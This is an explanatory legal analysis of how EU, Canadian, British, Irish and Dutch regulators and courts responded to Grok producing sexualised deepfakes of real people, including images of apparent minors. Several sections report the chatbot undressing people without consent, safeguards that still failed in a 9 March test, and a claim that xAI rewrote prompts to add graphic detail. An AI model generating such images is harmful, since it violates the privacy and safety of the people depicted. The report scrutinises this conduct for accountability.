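Ireland has a supporting role because X's European company, XIUC, is based in Dublin. Coimisiún na Meán, the Irish media regulator, helped the Commission prepare the case and is taking part in the investigation. Since the Commission has opened proceedings, neither Coimisiún na Meán nor any other national regulator can bring its own DSA case over the same suspected breaches. People can still complain to the DSA regulator in their own country. Data protection authorities and prosecutors keep their powers, which come from other laws.

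### Interim measures, commitments and fines

The Commission can demand information, interview people and inspect X's offices. It then has three ways to change what X does.

Interim measures are the fastest. The Commission can order them while a case continues if users face serious and urgent harm and there is a plausible case that the company broke the law. On 22 April 2024 it announced that it intended to impose them over TikTok Lite, an app that rewarded users for watching videos, and within two days TikTok had suspended the rewards. The Commission suspected that TikTok had launched the rewards without first assessing the risks, which is also one of its suspicions about Grok.

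The Commission did not do the same with Grok. According to heise online, it saw no need for immediate action because X had repeatedly adjusted its filters. That was a defensible reason for not acting against the @Grok account, which X had restricted twelve days earlier. But an order could have made X's voluntary limits binding and covered pictures already online, including the images of children that the CCDH found still accessible in mid-January. The US attorneys general had asked xAI to eliminate such images but had no power to order it. The Commission could at least have tried to make X remove them.

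A company can also offer commitments, which the Commission can make legally binding without finding a breach. TikTok's case ended this way in August 2024, three and a half months after it began. X could offer to let users decide whether Grok may edit their pictures, which was the attorneys general's fourth request. Unlike the letter X sent to Indonesia, a binding commitment would expose X to a fine if X broke it.

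Finally, the Commission can adopt a non-compliance decision, which establishes a breach and can include a fine of up to 6% of the provider's worldwide annual turnover. A provider with a turnover of €3 billion could be fined up to €180 million. The parties may well dispute whose turnover counts, because X now belongs to SpaceX, a much larger company.

Before such a decision, the Commission must issue preliminary findings, a formal statement of the breaches it believes it has found. The company can then inspect the Commission's file and reply in writing. For example, in *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026), published on 3 December, the European Commission accused Meta of failing to analyse particular tactics that scammers used in advertisements, including AI-generated fakes of public figures, and of failing to learn from a risk that had barely changed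 over four annual reports.

X does not appear to have received anything similar over Grok. As of 6 November, the enforcement log's only entry for X after the Grok case opened concerned a different matter. The log is incomplete because it omits the September 2025 request about Grok, but it does list the TikTok Lite warning and preliminary findings against other companies. On 3 December, the legal scholar Suzanne Vergnolle still treated the outcome as open.

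### Did X leave Grok out of its risk reports?

Vergnolle argues that the DSA should have helped prevent the scandal and that X's own risk reports show why it didn't. Her argument, which summarises a forthcoming study, has three premises:

1. Grok is part of X's service or a system related to it, so X had to assess it.
2. X's three annual risk reports neither mentioned nor assessed Grok as a risk.
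3. X rated the spread of CSAM on its platform as a "low risk item".

She concludes that X underestimated the danger and so failed to take measures that matched it.

The DSA does not define a "related system", so X could argue that Grok is not part of its service because XIUC runs the platform while xAI, a separate company, makes Grok. The Commission's press release describes Grok as a tool developed "by the provider of X", which does not reflect this division, and X's lawyers will probably point that out. The division is a reasonable defence for the standalone app, but a poor one for the @Grok account and the chat function, which X built into its own product.

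Even if X won this argument, Article 34 would still apply, because it also covers how people use a service. People were using X's threads to make and publish sexualised pictures, which is a use of X regardless of who made the software. Vergnolle therefore needs her broad reading of "related system" mainly for pictures that people make on Grok's own site and never post.

The Commission could regulate that site more directly if it had enough users in the EU. In August 2026 it designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine, so a standalone chatbot can have systemic risk duties of its own. The log does not list Grok. Vergnolle cites an estimate of 83.5 million monthly Grok users worldwide in late 2025, and more than half of them would have had to be in the EU for Grok to pass the threshold.

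X can partly defend the missing assessment on timing, because its third report covers July 2024 to June 2025 and could not have assessed a button that appeared in December 2025. But Grok gained its image generator and photo editor during that period. X also had to carry out a special assessment before a critical launch, regardless of the date of its next annual report.

X published its third report as a summary, so a confidential version may say more about Grok. The Commission can check this, because X has to send it the assessments. Still, it would be odd for X to remove every mention of a product it was advertising.

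The published text of the third report shows little sign of new analysis. X wrote that its controls reduced the risk in most areas to "a low or medium level", and the same sentence appears in the previous year's *TIUC DSA SRA Report 2024*. Companies often reuse wording in compliance documents, and the detailed ratings may have changed. But X's overall conclusion stayed the same even though it had added a tool for altering photographs of strangers between the two reports.

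Vergnolle quotes one of X's reports, which calls CSAM a "highly adversarial area" but rates the risk as low, concluding that X's controls were managing it. X could reply that the rating describes the risk that remains after those controls. It could also point out that Vergnolle does not give the year of the report. If the rating dates from 2023, X made it before Grok could produce images.

A low rating may have been fair for the material that platforms usually deal with, much of which they find by comparing uploads with databases of known abuse images. That method cannot recognise a picture that Grok has just made, so X needed to reconsider the rating once Grok could edit photographs of children. Vergnolle adds that X saw protecting minors mostly as checking their ages and controlling their access to the platform. Age checks do not protect a girl whose photo someone else uploads.

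Vergnolle overstates the evidence when she writes that Grok made at least 23,000 CSAM images, because that number is the CCDH's estimate, which includes images of swimwear. She also cites reports that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025. That is a small team for a service of Grok's size, but it concerns xAI's staffing, so it is evidence against X only if X was responsible for Grok's risks.

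X could also blame its users. According to CREATe, a research centre, X warned in January that anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it. That may be a fair rule for users, but it is no defence under Article 34, because X has to assess misuse by users. Free expression would be a stronger defence, since X stressed it in its reports and Article 35 requires X to consider it. That argument supports keeping an image generator for lawful adult content, but it hardly supports letting users digitally undress real women without their consent.

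Recent cases suggest that the Commission would agree with Vergnolle about generic assessments. According to *What the first half of 2026 tells us about DSA enforcement* (Sarah K, 2026), it fined the shopping platform Temu partly for relying on general information about e-commerce instead of examining its own service. In April the Commission also accused Meta of giving too little weight to outside evidence about young children on Facebook and Instagram. X, too, had outside evidence about Grok from May 2025.

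Vergnolle's argument is convincing about Grok inside X, but less so about the standalone product. It does not show that a proper assessment would have prevented the abuse, because X could have assessed Grok and rated the risk low again. The duty to assess risk works only if someone checks the company's assessment in time. The auditors mostly did not, and the Commission's September questions did not stop X from adding the edit button.

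### The €120 million fine and the length of a case

The Commission had already fined X €120 million on 5 December 2025, a few weeks before the surge in Grok images. The fine was for misleading blue checkmarks, a lack of transparency about advertising, and failure to give researchers enough access to data, and was unrelated to Grok. According to *EU vows to defend its stand against X* (Cook and Chan, 2026), it was the first penalty under the DSA, and X is challenging it in court with support from the US government.

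Boursorama's *L'UE accepte des mesures correctives de X après l'amende prononcée fin 2025* (2026) reports that on 15 July 2026 the Commission accepted X's plan to remedy those same breaches. The plan does not settle the Grok case. The Commission accepted it two years and seven months after opening its investigation into the breaches, and victims of Grok might face a similar wait for a remedy.

The enforcement log allows a rough comparison with the other completed cases.

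| Case | Opened | Preliminary findings | Fine | Opening to fine |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| X, checkmarks, advertising and data | December 2023 | July 2024 | €120 million, December 2025 | 24 months |
| AliExpress | March 2024 | June 2025 | €550 million, July 2026 | 28 months |
| Temu | October 2024 | July 2025 | €200 million, May 2026 | 19 months |
| X, Grok | January 2026 | None by early December | None | Still open |

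At the same pace, a fine over Grok would come between August 2027 and May 2028. That may be optimistic, because the table includes only cases that reached a fine. The Commission took 31 months just to issue its preliminary findings against Meta over scam advertisements.

Ten months without a preliminary finding is therefore normal for the Commission, though it had promised to treat Grok "as a matter of priority". The delay is harder to justify for the special risk assessment, because the Commission should know whether X ever sent one and mainly has to decide whether the photo editor was a critical change. It could have issued a narrow finding on this and continued to investigate the rest, as it did in the older case against X. However, a court might overturn a weak finding, and X has already shown it will sue.

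Splitting the older case also delayed part of it. The Commission first fined X over checkmarks, advertising and data. Almost three years after the investigation began, it still had not settled other questions, including how X handles reports of illegal content. That question may matter as much as the Grok case to someone like the student, who reported her picture and got no reply.

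## Data protection law in Canada, the United Kingdom and Ireland

Ofcom and the European Commission had to work out how far Grok belonged to X. Privacy regulators could largely skip that question because data protection law applies to any organisation that handles information about people. Canada and the UK opened cases against xAI as well as X, and Ireland opened one against X's Dublin company. On 11 June 2026, Canada's Privacy Commissioner, Philippe Dufresne, found that X Corp. and xAI had broken the law, but he could neither fine them nor order them to change anything. The British and Irish regulators can do both, but neither appears to have reached a decision by early December.

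### Why a fake picture is personal information

PIPEDA, Canada's federal privacy law for businesses, defines personal information as information about an identifiable individual. The student whose bar photo strangers altered is easy to identify. According to Dufresne, the Privacy Commissioner of Canada, false information about a person is still that person's information. The altered picture appears to be about her, so his reasoning rules out an argument by xAI that it reveals nothing about her body because Grok invented it.

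European law also treats false data about a person as personal data. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which the UK kept in its own version after leaving the EU, gives people a right to correct inaccurate data about them, and that right would be useless if false data did not count. RPC's *ICO opens formal investigations into X’s data processing regarding Grok AI* (2026) reports that 61 data protection authorities issued a joint statement on AI-made imagery on 23 February, so Canada is not alone in treating these pictures as a privacy matter. Grok also had to use the student's original photo to make the fake, so the argument holds even if the fake itself is not personal data.

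The next step is to identify who collected, used or disclosed the information. When a stranger tags @Grok under the student's post, xAI receives her photo, alters it and publishes the result. That makes the developer responsible as well as the platform. It is much harder to say that a developer used the photo if it releases a model for people to run on their own computers, because it never receives the photo.

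PIPEDA lets the form of consent depend on how sensitive the information is and what the person would reasonably expect. A company can usually assume that people in a group photo consent to having its colours brightened, without asking each of them. Dufresne required express consent for sexualised deepfakes. The content is sensitive, people who post holiday photos don't expect strangers to make sexual images from them, and those images can lead to job loss or blackmail.

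### How Canada investigated

Dufresne opened two complaints on his own initiative on 15 January, one against X Corp. and one against xAI. Both companies are American, but PIPEDA covers foreign businesses with a real and substantial connection to Canada. X Corp. reported about 8.8 million daily users there and xAI about 1.3 million. The companies could also handle information about Canadians who had never used either service, as is true of many people in Grok's pictures.

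He set out to determine whether the companies had obtained valid consent to use people's information for sexualised deepfakes, and whether a reasonable person would consider it appropriate to use that information for an image service capable of making such deepfakes.

Dufresne relied on the companies' written answers and on public sources. He reported no tests of Grok by his own office, whereas Ofcom had run its own. He could therefore say that the companies had failed to prove their safeguards worked, but not how often the safeguards failed in June.

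### Who is responsible for the user's request?

Both companies acknowledged that they had no process for asking the people in the pictures for consent. They argued that they didn't need one because the user, in X Corp.'s words, "initiated and determined" any use of personal information. Both added that people used the tools for personal and artistic purposes, which PIPEDA largely exempts.

Dufresne noted that the companies had built the tool and ran it as a business, and he pointed to their privacy policies. xAI's policy states that the company collects users' prompts and uploaded images, including information about other people, and Grok's output. X Corp.'s policy covers posts and replies.

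Dufresne was right that a user's responsibility does not remove the company's. The companies themselves claimed only that users bear "primary responsibility", which allows that others may bear some too. The exemption for personal use protects a person acting privately, which xAI was not. He did not separately address artistic purposes, but PIPEDA exempts an organisation only if it uses the information solely for artistic, journalistic or literary purposes. A company that sells subscriptions to an image generator would struggle to meet that condition.

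### Was the purpose appropriate?

The second question matters because, in Canada, consent does not make every use of information lawful. Dufresne applied four factors from an earlier court case: how sensitive the information is, whether the business has a genuine need for it, whether a less invasive method would work about as well, and whether the loss of privacy outweighs the benefit.

He accepted that both companies had a genuine interest in offering an image generator, but not one that made sexualised deepfakes of people without their consent. He thought a less invasive product was available at comparable cost, because the companies could have built strong safeguards before launch. They could still have offered the image editor, and would have lost only a use they said they never wanted.

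This part of the finding is easier to challenge than the part on consent. X Corp. and xAI said they had never intended to make sexualised deepfakes, and Dufresne assessed a service "capable of" producing them. The companies' lawyers could argue in court that this capability doesn't establish a purpose, since almost any image editor can produce something its maker doesn't want. But that argument gets weaker the longer a company knows about the misuse and leaves the tool running, and users had been using Grok to digitally undress women since May 2025.

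Dufresne also acknowledged that some adults might agree to sexualised deepfakes of themselves, that the companies' terms did not seem to forbid this, and that checking consent could be impractical on a service as large as X. He thought this did not excuse the companies, because they had created the difficulty by how they designed and released the tool. If they could not check consent, they had to prevent the images. Consenting adults would then be unable to make such images of themselves with the tool, which seems a minor loss.

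### The late privacy assessments

A privacy impact assessment is a company's written analysis of how a product could harm people's privacy and what the company will do about it. X Corp.'s assessment covered Aurora, the image model that xAI introduced in December 2024. xAI replaced Aurora with Grok Imagine in July 2025, but X Corp. did not add the new model to its assessment until March 2026, about eight months later and more than two months after the scandal began.

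X Corp. wrote that the events of late December showed that its incident response protocol was effective. Dufresne disagreed, because the companies took more than ten days to introduce their main technical restrictions.

xAI had assessed Grok in general but not the @Grok account. It argued that the account processed no new kind of data and merely gave people another way to generate a picture and post it. Dufresne replied that the effect on privacy was very different, since @Grok showed the picture to everyone who could see the thread. His point is hard to dispute. xAI's argument treats publication as a technical detail, when for the student it was much of the harm.

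xAI had at least considered that someone might use Grok for sexual exploitation or blackmail. It rated the periodic generation of sexualised deepfakes as a "low" risk, the same rating X gave to child sexual abuse material in one of its European risk reports. One of its precautions was to limit how many requests people could make without logging in, so that it could link abuse to an account and ban the user. That was little use against @Grok, because everyone who tags the account is already logged in to X.

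X Corp. told Dufresne in March that its changes had cut "unwanted sexual content violations by Grok" by about half. It did not give the original number, so he could not tell how many such images remained. xAI gave him no figures on how well its changes to the standalone app and website had worked.

### The five recommendations

Dufresne sent the companies his preliminary findings and recommendations before he published the report. They disagreed with his conclusions but agreed to four of the five recommendations.

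| Recommendation | Timetable | Response |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Suspend Grok Imagine on every product until the companies show that their safeguards prevent sexualised deepfakes | Immediately | Refused |
| Set up a formal process for finding and reducing privacy risks in image tools and other new products | Six months | Accepted, though the companies said they already had one and were refining it |
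| Provide an independent audit of the safeguards on all three Grok services, with statistics | Every year until the problem is fully resolved | Accepted |
| Document regular, proactive checks for deepfakes that get past the safeguards | Six months | Accepted |
| Report progress on warnings to users, complaint handling and risk assessments | Three months | Accepted |

The companies also promised quarterly reports with evidence on how well their safeguards and removal systems work.

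The companies refused the suspension because they considered their newer measures sufficient. xAI said it had become better at rejecting requests to remove clothing and at recognising minors. Dufresne called the safeguards encouraging but unproven, and noted that the companies wrote of measures that "will improve" their performance. He therefore classed the complaints as well-founded and unresolved.

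Suspension was the only recommendation that would have stopped the harm at once, and it would have given xAI a strong reason to prove that its filters worked. The other four produce useful information but let the company keep the product running while it gathers the evidence. But suspending Grok Imagine everywhere would have taken the tool from many people who were using it lawfully, and Dufresne had no test results of his own showing that the June safeguards were failing. Still, the companies had the data, so the burden of proof belonged with them.

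The first quarterly report and the three-month update should have arrived around September, and the six-month deadlines fall around 11 December. Neither Dufresne nor the companies appear to have published any of this material by early December.

### What Dufresne can do about a refusal

Canada's privacy commissioner cannot issue binding orders or impose fines. In his office's *Privacy Commissioner of Canada investigation into the Grok chatbot and sexualized deepfakes* (2026), Dufresne used the case to ask for both powers and for a legal duty on companies to assess high-risk projects. The government has promised to modernise the privacy law. It introduced a separate bill on the safety of social media and chatbots the day before the Grok report, and had already proposed extending the criminal law on intimate images to deepfakes.

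Dufresne's one way to seek a binding order is to apply to the Federal Court, which PIPEDA allows him to do within a year of his report. The court can order a company to correct its practices. He does not appear to have applied yet. The judge would consider the evidence afresh, so the companies could contest every finding again, and that can take years. Dufresne's office published its findings against Facebook over the Cambridge Analytica scandal in April 2019, but an appeal court did not agree that the company had broken the law until September 2024.

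Dufresne's recommendations are therefore no more binding on xAI than the letter from the US attorneys general, and the request for a suspension failed. But he got detailed answers, and the public learned what was in them. The attorneys general had doubted in January that xAI's restrictions solved the problem, while Dufresne could show that xAI had rated the risk as low and that X Corp. had assessed the new model months late. The power to compel evidence, which US attorneys general also have, probably helped him more than a sternly worded demand would have.

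### The British investigation

The UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) contacted XIUC and xAI on 7 January and opened formal investigations into both on 3 February. *X marks the spot*, a commentary by the law firm Macfarlanes, describes the ICO's case as arguably more straightforward than Ofcom's.

The ICO is examining whether the companies used people's data lawfully, fairly and transparently, and whether they built adequate safeguards into Grok (ICO, 2026). It will look at their design choices and their legal basis for using the data. Consent is one such basis under the GDPR, but a company can also rely on its "legitimate interests" if these outweigh the effect on the person. xAI could make a reasonable case that its legitimate interests cover photo editing in general, but hardly that they cover generating images that undress strangers.

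The ICO can demand information, inspect a company's systems and order it to change how it uses data. It can also fine a company up to £17.5 million or 4% of its annual worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. It could therefore order xAI to change the standalone app, which Ofcom could not do. The ICO must first find sufficient evidence of a breach and consider the companies' reply.

The investigation was still open on 8 October, according to *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents* (Stan, 2026). The ICO had begun supervising eleven large AI developers in 2025, and ten of them, including Google, Meta and OpenAI, have since changed how they handle personal data or promised to. *Major AI Firms Pledge Data Protection Changes Following ICO Push* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the promises include tougher checks on safeguards. The ICO paused its supervision of the eleventh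 developer, xAI, because of the Grok investigation. The pause makes sense if the ICO wants to keep friendly discussions separate from a case that could end in a fine, but xAI has so far made no comparable public commitments.

Some ICO fines do become final. Wraight (2026), in *ICO's £14.47m fine on Reddit becomes final as appeal is withdrawn*, reported that in early December Reddit withdrew its appeal against a £14.47 million penalty for failing to protect children's data and must pay in full. The ICO had announced that investigation 21 months earlier, in March 2025. At the same pace, a fine over Grok would become final around November 2027.

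xAI may be harder to pursue than X because it is based in the United States. The ICO fined Clearview AI, an American facial recognition company, in 2022 and was still arguing in 2025 over whether UK law applied to it. xAI has a weaker argument, since it offers Grok directly to people in Britain. People can also sue for themselves, and a British MP has brought a privacy claim over Grok images.

### The Irish inquiry

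Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) is the lead GDPR regulator for X across the EU, because XIUC is in Dublin. It notified the company of an inquiry on 16 February and announced it the next day. The Data Protection Commission (2026) named four articles of the GDPR:

- Article 5 sets out the basic principles, such as fairness, transparency and accuracy.
- Article 6 requires a legal basis for using personal data.
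- Article 25 requires companies to build data protection into a product's design and default settings.
- Article 35 requires a written assessment before any use of data that is likely to be high-risk.

The GDPR articles at issue in Ireland cover much the same ground as the Canadian case. If X's European company was as late with its assessment as X Corp. was, a breach of Article 35 should be the easiest to prove. The DPC can fine a company up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover for breaches of Articles 5 and 6, but only half as much for breaches of Articles 25 and 35. Turnover usually means that of the whole corporate group. If the DPC counted SpaceX, and the group's turnover were €15 billion, the maximum fines would be €600 million and €300 million.

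The inquiry concerns Grok within X and names only XIUC, so it seems not to cover the standalone app, which xAI runs. The app can still fall under the GDPR. If xAI has no establishment in the EU, it has no lead regulator there, and any national authority can investigate it.

XIUC will probably repeat the defence that users are responsible, but a recent judgment makes that defence harder in Europe than in Canada. In *Russmedia*, decided on 2 December 2025, the EU's Court of Justice considered a fake advertisement that used a woman's photos without her consent and presented her as offering sexual services. A user had written it, but the court held that the website's operator was also responsible for her data and had to check such advertisements before publishing them. X can argue that a social network differs from a classified advertising site, but the operator in *Russmedia* had only published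 what a user supplied, whereas Grok made the picture.

The Data Protection Commission (DPC) works slowly on cases of this size. It reports that it finished four large inquiries in 2025, with fines of almost €531 million. All but about €1 million of that came from one case against TikTok that had taken more than three and a half years. The DPC had 87 statutory inquiries in progress at the end of the year, according to Maples Group's *Spotlight on the Irish Data Protection Commission’s Annual Report*. One was an older inquiry into X's use of people's posts to train Grok. The DPC opened it in April 2025, and Arthur Cox's *The Data Protection Commission’s 2025 Annual Report* describes it as ongoing.

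The fines have also had little immediate effect. The DPC had imposed more than €4 billion since 2018 but collected less than €20 million, under half a percent, according to The Irish Times' *How Ireland’s regulators are taking action against Big Tech* (2026). The rest is uncollected because of appeals.

The DPC has moved much faster when it has asked X to stop something specific. In August 2024 it applied to the Irish High Court over Grok's training data, and X agreed within days to suspend its use of Europeans' posts. After the DPC made a request in November 2026, X paused training on information about other people that its AI agent, Grok Bot, had gathered, according to EconoTimes' *X Confirms Pause in Grok Bot Data Use After Irish Regulator Request* (2026). The DPC does not appear to have sought a court order over the deepfakes.

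### Why Canada finished first

| | Canada | United Kingdom | Ireland |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Opened | 15 January | 3 February | 16 February |
| Companies | X Corp. and xAI | XIUC and xAI | XIUC |
| Largest possible fine | None | £17.5 million or 4% of turnover | €20 million or 4% of turnover |
| Can the regulator order changes? | No, only a court can | Yes | Yes |
| Position in early December | Breach found, not resolved | Open | Open |

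Dufresne finished in less than five months. He covered both companies in one report because he considered the matter urgent, and he did not wait for tests. His lack of power to impose fines probably also helped him finish quickly. X Corp. and xAI risked some embarrassment but no money, so they had little reason to fight him at every stage. A regulator planning a fine of several hundred million euros has to prepare its case for a long appeal.

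Temporary limits during the investigations would have made the delay matter less, but neither the ICO nor the DPC appears to have ordered any. Their larger powers have so far made no visible difference to the people in the pictures. Those powers could still matter a good deal, because ignoring a British enforcement notice would expose xAI to a second fine, whereas it could refuse to suspend Grok Imagine in Canada without legal penalty.

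Dufresne's report may also shorten the other cases, since the ICO and the DPC now know which assessments to ask for and how the companies will defend themselves. If Canada's Parliament gives him the powers he wants, his own investigations will probably take longer, because companies will have more to lose.

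## Court orders and criminal investigations in Europe

On 26 March 2026, while the British and Irish privacy regulators were still investigating, a judge in Amsterdam ordered xAI and X to stop Grok from undressing people who live in the Netherlands. The ruling came 50 days after a Dutch non-profit first wrote to the companies.

The Dutch non-profit asked a court for an injunction, a member of parliament sued in London over images of herself, and prosecutors in Paris opened a criminal case.

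| | Injunction | Victim's claim | Criminal case |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who starts it | Anyone with a legal interest in stopping the conduct | The person harmed | Prosecutors |
| What they must show | In urgent proceedings, a plausible and pressing case | That the company probably broke the law and harmed her | Guilt, usually including knowledge or intent |
| What it can bring | An order, with a penalty for disobedience | Compensation, sometimes an order | Fines or prison |
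| Main Grok case | Offlimits against xAI and X | Jess Asato against xAI | Paris inquiry into Musk, X and xAI |
| Position in early December | Order made, no known penalty paid | Defence filed, no known trial date | Judges investigating, no known charges |

### Why Offlimits did not wait

Offlimits, an Amsterdam non-profit that works against online sexual abuse, received a surge of reports after the "Edit Image" button appeared and concluded that regulators were moving too slowly given the harm (Jahangir, 2026, *Dutch Court Orders X, Grok to Stop AI-generated Sexual Abuse Content*). On 4 February, Offlimits demanded that xAI and X stop Grok from undressing real people without their consent and from making child sexual abuse material. The companies' lawyers replied on 6 March, after Offlimits had sued and six days before the hearing.

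Offlimits used summary proceedings, in which a single judge makes a provisional decision on an urgent matter. Dutch law lets a non-profit sue on behalf of people whose interests it represents. The judge explained in Rechtbank Amsterdam's *Vonnis in kort geding van 26 maart 2026* (2026), the Dutch text of the judgment, that Offlimits had to meet fewer conditions because it asked for no damages, and that it did not have to name any victims. This helps because a woman who finds a fake of herself may not want her name in a lawsuit about it, but it also means that none of the victims gets compensation.

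The companies objected that Offlimits had not tried hard enough to negotiate, which the law requires before a case like this. The judge rejected the objection because the companies had left a letter from Offlimits unanswered for a month.

### The safeguards and the test of 9 March

Both sides told the judge that Grok should not make these images, but they disagreed about whether it still could. In their letter of 6 March, the companies' lawyers wrote that their clients "categorically reject any suggestion" that it could. The lawyers cited xAI's January filters and the paywall on the @Grok account.

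The judge found problems in the companies' account before turning to the evidence. The companies said that Grok could no longer make CSAM, but also that it was technically impossible to guarantee this completely. Their list of services covered by the January safeguards did not include the standalone app.

On 9 March the two sides met at the lawyers' office. Offlimits said that Grok still produced the images, and the lawyers asked for the prompts, dates and account details. After the meeting, Offlimits uploaded a photo of a real person and had Grok turn it into a video of the person in a sexualised setting. Grok did not check whether the person had agreed, and the companies did not dispute this.

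The judge gave weight to the timing, writing that Offlimits made the video on the day the companies sent their categorical denial. Elsewhere the judgment dates the denial letter to 6 March, three days before the video. The error matters little because the companies held the same position at the hearing.

Offlimits also produced images of a girl it described as about 14. The judge considered one of them clearly sexualised but could not establish the age of an invented person, so did not decide whether the image was illegal. The judge found it sufficient that users could still get Grok to produce images approaching the legal limit.

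The companies answered that they had repeated Offlimits' prompts and that Grok's chat function inside X had refused them. This was weak evidence, because it covered only one of Grok's services and an image generator can refuse a prompt that it accepted a few days earlier. The companies also admitted that they had not tested prompts containing children's ages, because doing so is illegal. That makes it hard for any company to check its filters, but without such tests they had no basis for claiming that such images were impossible.

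One video and a few pictures showed that the safeguards could fail, but not how often. That was enough because the companies had claimed complete success and the judge needed only reasonable doubt. If xAI had claimed only to block nearly all such requests, a single video would not have refuted the claim, but xAI would have been admitting that Grok still undressed some people.

The companies also argued, much as they did in Canada, that the user makes the picture and Grok is only the instrument. The judge replied that xAI controls what Grok can do and is therefore the right party to prevent unlawful images, whether or not it is liable for them. A victim who wants compensation would still have to prove that xAI is liable, because the judge did not decide that question. Jahangir treats the ruling as a rejection of the companies' argument about liability, but the judge did not go that far.

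### Separate orders for xAI and X

| Company | What the judge ordered | Maximum penalty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| xAI | Stop making or spreading sexual images that undress people living in the Netherlands without their express consent, and stop making or spreading CSAM in the Netherlands | €10 million |
| X Corp. | Do not offer Grok in X while xAI breaks the undressing ban | €10 million |
| XIUC | Do not offer Grok in X while xAI breaks either ban | €10 million |

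Each company must also confirm to Offlimits in writing how it has complied.

The undressing ban covers people whom Grok undresses "partly or entirely", so it would probably have covered the bikini edit of the student at the bar if she had lived in Amsterdam. The judge based the ban on the GDPR, so it did not matter whether such a picture counts as intimate.

The orders against X Corp. and XIUC allow X to keep Grok as long as Grok complies. If it does not, X must remove the whole chatbot, including its text functions. The orders cover Grok inside X, which the blocks in Southeast Asia mostly did not. The order against X Corp. is narrower because that company does not offer X in the Netherlands, and the judge had no jurisdiction over pictures of invented children that the company spreads outside the country.

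Each company that disobeys owes €100,000 for every day or part of a day, up to a cap of €10 million, which it would reach after 100 days. The orders at the end of the judgment set a separate cap for each company, so if all three disobeyed, they would owe €300,000 a day and up to €30 million in total. PPC Land's *Dutch court bans Grok from generating non consensual nude images* (2026) correctly gives the cap as €10 million per entity. Golunova's *The Amsterdam District Court issued an immediate ban on Grok-generated sexual deepfakes* (2026) gives a single figure, and the judge also mentions only one maximum of €10 million in the reasoning.

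The penalty accrues by the day, so xAI would owe the same amount for one forbidden picture as for a thousand made on the same day. Once a company reaches its cap, Offlimits would have to go back to court for a new penalty. Even €30 million is a small sum for SpaceX, and the prospect of losing Grok from X may worry the companies more. Offlimits would receive the money, so it has a good reason to keep testing.

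### Does the order apply worldwide?

Offlimits (2026) announced that the ruling "applies worldwide". It argues that the judge prohibited Grok from undressing people who live in the Netherlands, and that because Grok does not check where the person in a photo lives, xAI must switch the function off everywhere. Karlijn Han, one of Offlimits' lawyers, told Jahangir the same.

The judge limited the undressing ban to images of people living in the Netherlands, and the CSAM ban to what xAI does in the Netherlands. The undressing ban applies wherever the user is. The judge reasoned that a victim who lives in the Netherlands suffers the harm there even when X spreads the picture abroad.

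The order applies based on where the person in the picture lives, so xAI breaches it if a man in Texas has Grok undress a woman who lives in Utrecht. xAI does not breach the order when a man in Utrecht does the same to a woman who lives in Texas, although he may be committing a crime himself. X's geoblocking therefore does not satisfy the order, because it depends on where the user is.

Offlimits is right about the ruling's practical effect as long as xAI cannot tell who lives in the Netherlands. A filter that recognised Dutch residents in holiday photos would be hard to build and would create another privacy problem, so the simplest way to comply is to refuse these edits for everyone. But xAI's legal duty covers only the about 18 million people who live in the Netherlands, and a woman in Texas could not use the ruling if Grok edited a photo to undress her.

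### After the ruling

The companies had ten working days after Offlimits served the judgment to explain how they had complied. They had four weeks to appeal, but the order took effect immediately, whether or not they appealed. Neither an appeal nor a compliance statement appears to be public, and there is no sign that any of the companies has paid a penalty. They may have sent Offlimits a statement privately, since the judge did not require them to publish anything.

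Grok reportedly still made sexualised deepfakes of famous women in June, but these would breach the order only if at least one of the women lived in the Netherlands. To claim a penalty, Offlimits would need an example that the ban covers and the date it was made. Under Dutch law, the right to collect a daily penalty lapses after six months unless the claimant acts to preserve it, so by early December Offlimits could no longer collect any penalties from before early June unless it had done so.

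XIUC is the easiest of the three companies to collect from, because Irish courts enforce Dutch judgments under EU law. US courts often refuse to enforce foreign penalties, so Offlimits could have trouble collecting from xAI, the company with the most direct control over Grok.

### Jess Asato's claim

Jess Asato, a British Labour MP, publicly criticised sexual deepfakes in January. Users then had Grok make pictures of her in a bikini and a video that showed her, according to her claim, "being chloroformed and prepared for a sexual assault". On 3 June she sued xAI at the High Court in London. *A UK MP's lawsuit could decide whether xAI answers for what Grok* (Stanciuc, 2026) calls the case the first high-profile British test of whether an AI developer is directly liable for what its tool generates.

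Asato argues that xAI is responsible because of how it designed and trained Grok, even though users wrote the prompts. She is suing for misuse of private information and breach of data protection law. *UK lawmaker says she is suing Elon Musk's company over fake Grok* (ABC News, 2026) reports that she compared Grok to a car with a manufacturing fault, since recalling the car does not undo the harm it has already caused. Similarly, xAI's January restrictions don't answer a claim for damages. She is not suing under British product liability law, though, because it mainly covers physical injury and damage to property.

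xAI's written defence, dated 29 October, denies liability on both grounds. The company says it removed the images that broke its terms, including the video. It argues that sensible people would see that the remaining images are fictitious and "implausible", so that Asato has no reasonable expectation of privacy in them, as Claims Journal's *Musk's SpaceXSI Denies Liability in UK Lawmaker's Over Grok Images Suit* (2026) reports.

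In a claim for misuse of private information, the court first asks whether the person had a reasonable expectation of privacy. If she did, the court weighs her privacy against free expression. In *McKennitt v Ash* (2006), the Court of Appeal held that information can be private even if it is false, so xAI cannot win merely by showing that the pictures are fake. It has a better argument that an obvious fake reveals nothing about Asato that viewers would believe. That may be true of a cartoonish scene, but an edited photo of an MP in a bikini can look like an ordinary holiday picture.

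The data protection claim does not depend on whether anyone believed the images were real. xAI's defence to this claim is that it "did not determine the content" of users' prompts. But the law applies more broadly to whoever decides why and how to use someone's data, and xAI built the system that processed the pictures. Asato also says the company admits rewriting users' requests to add its own graphic details. If the court agrees that it did, xAI helped determine what the pictures showed as well as how Grok made them.

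Asato wants damages and a formal acknowledgement that xAI acted unlawfully. She is also asking the court to make xAI adopt "effective and permanent technical measures" so that Grok cannot create manipulated images of her (Stanciuc, 2026, *UK MP asks High Court to force xAI to stop Grok making*). xAI says she is not entitled to such an order. The order she wants would protect only her, whereas the Dutch order protects a whole population, but xAI would face a similar practical problem. To protect her alone, Grok would have to recognise her face in any photo a user uploads.

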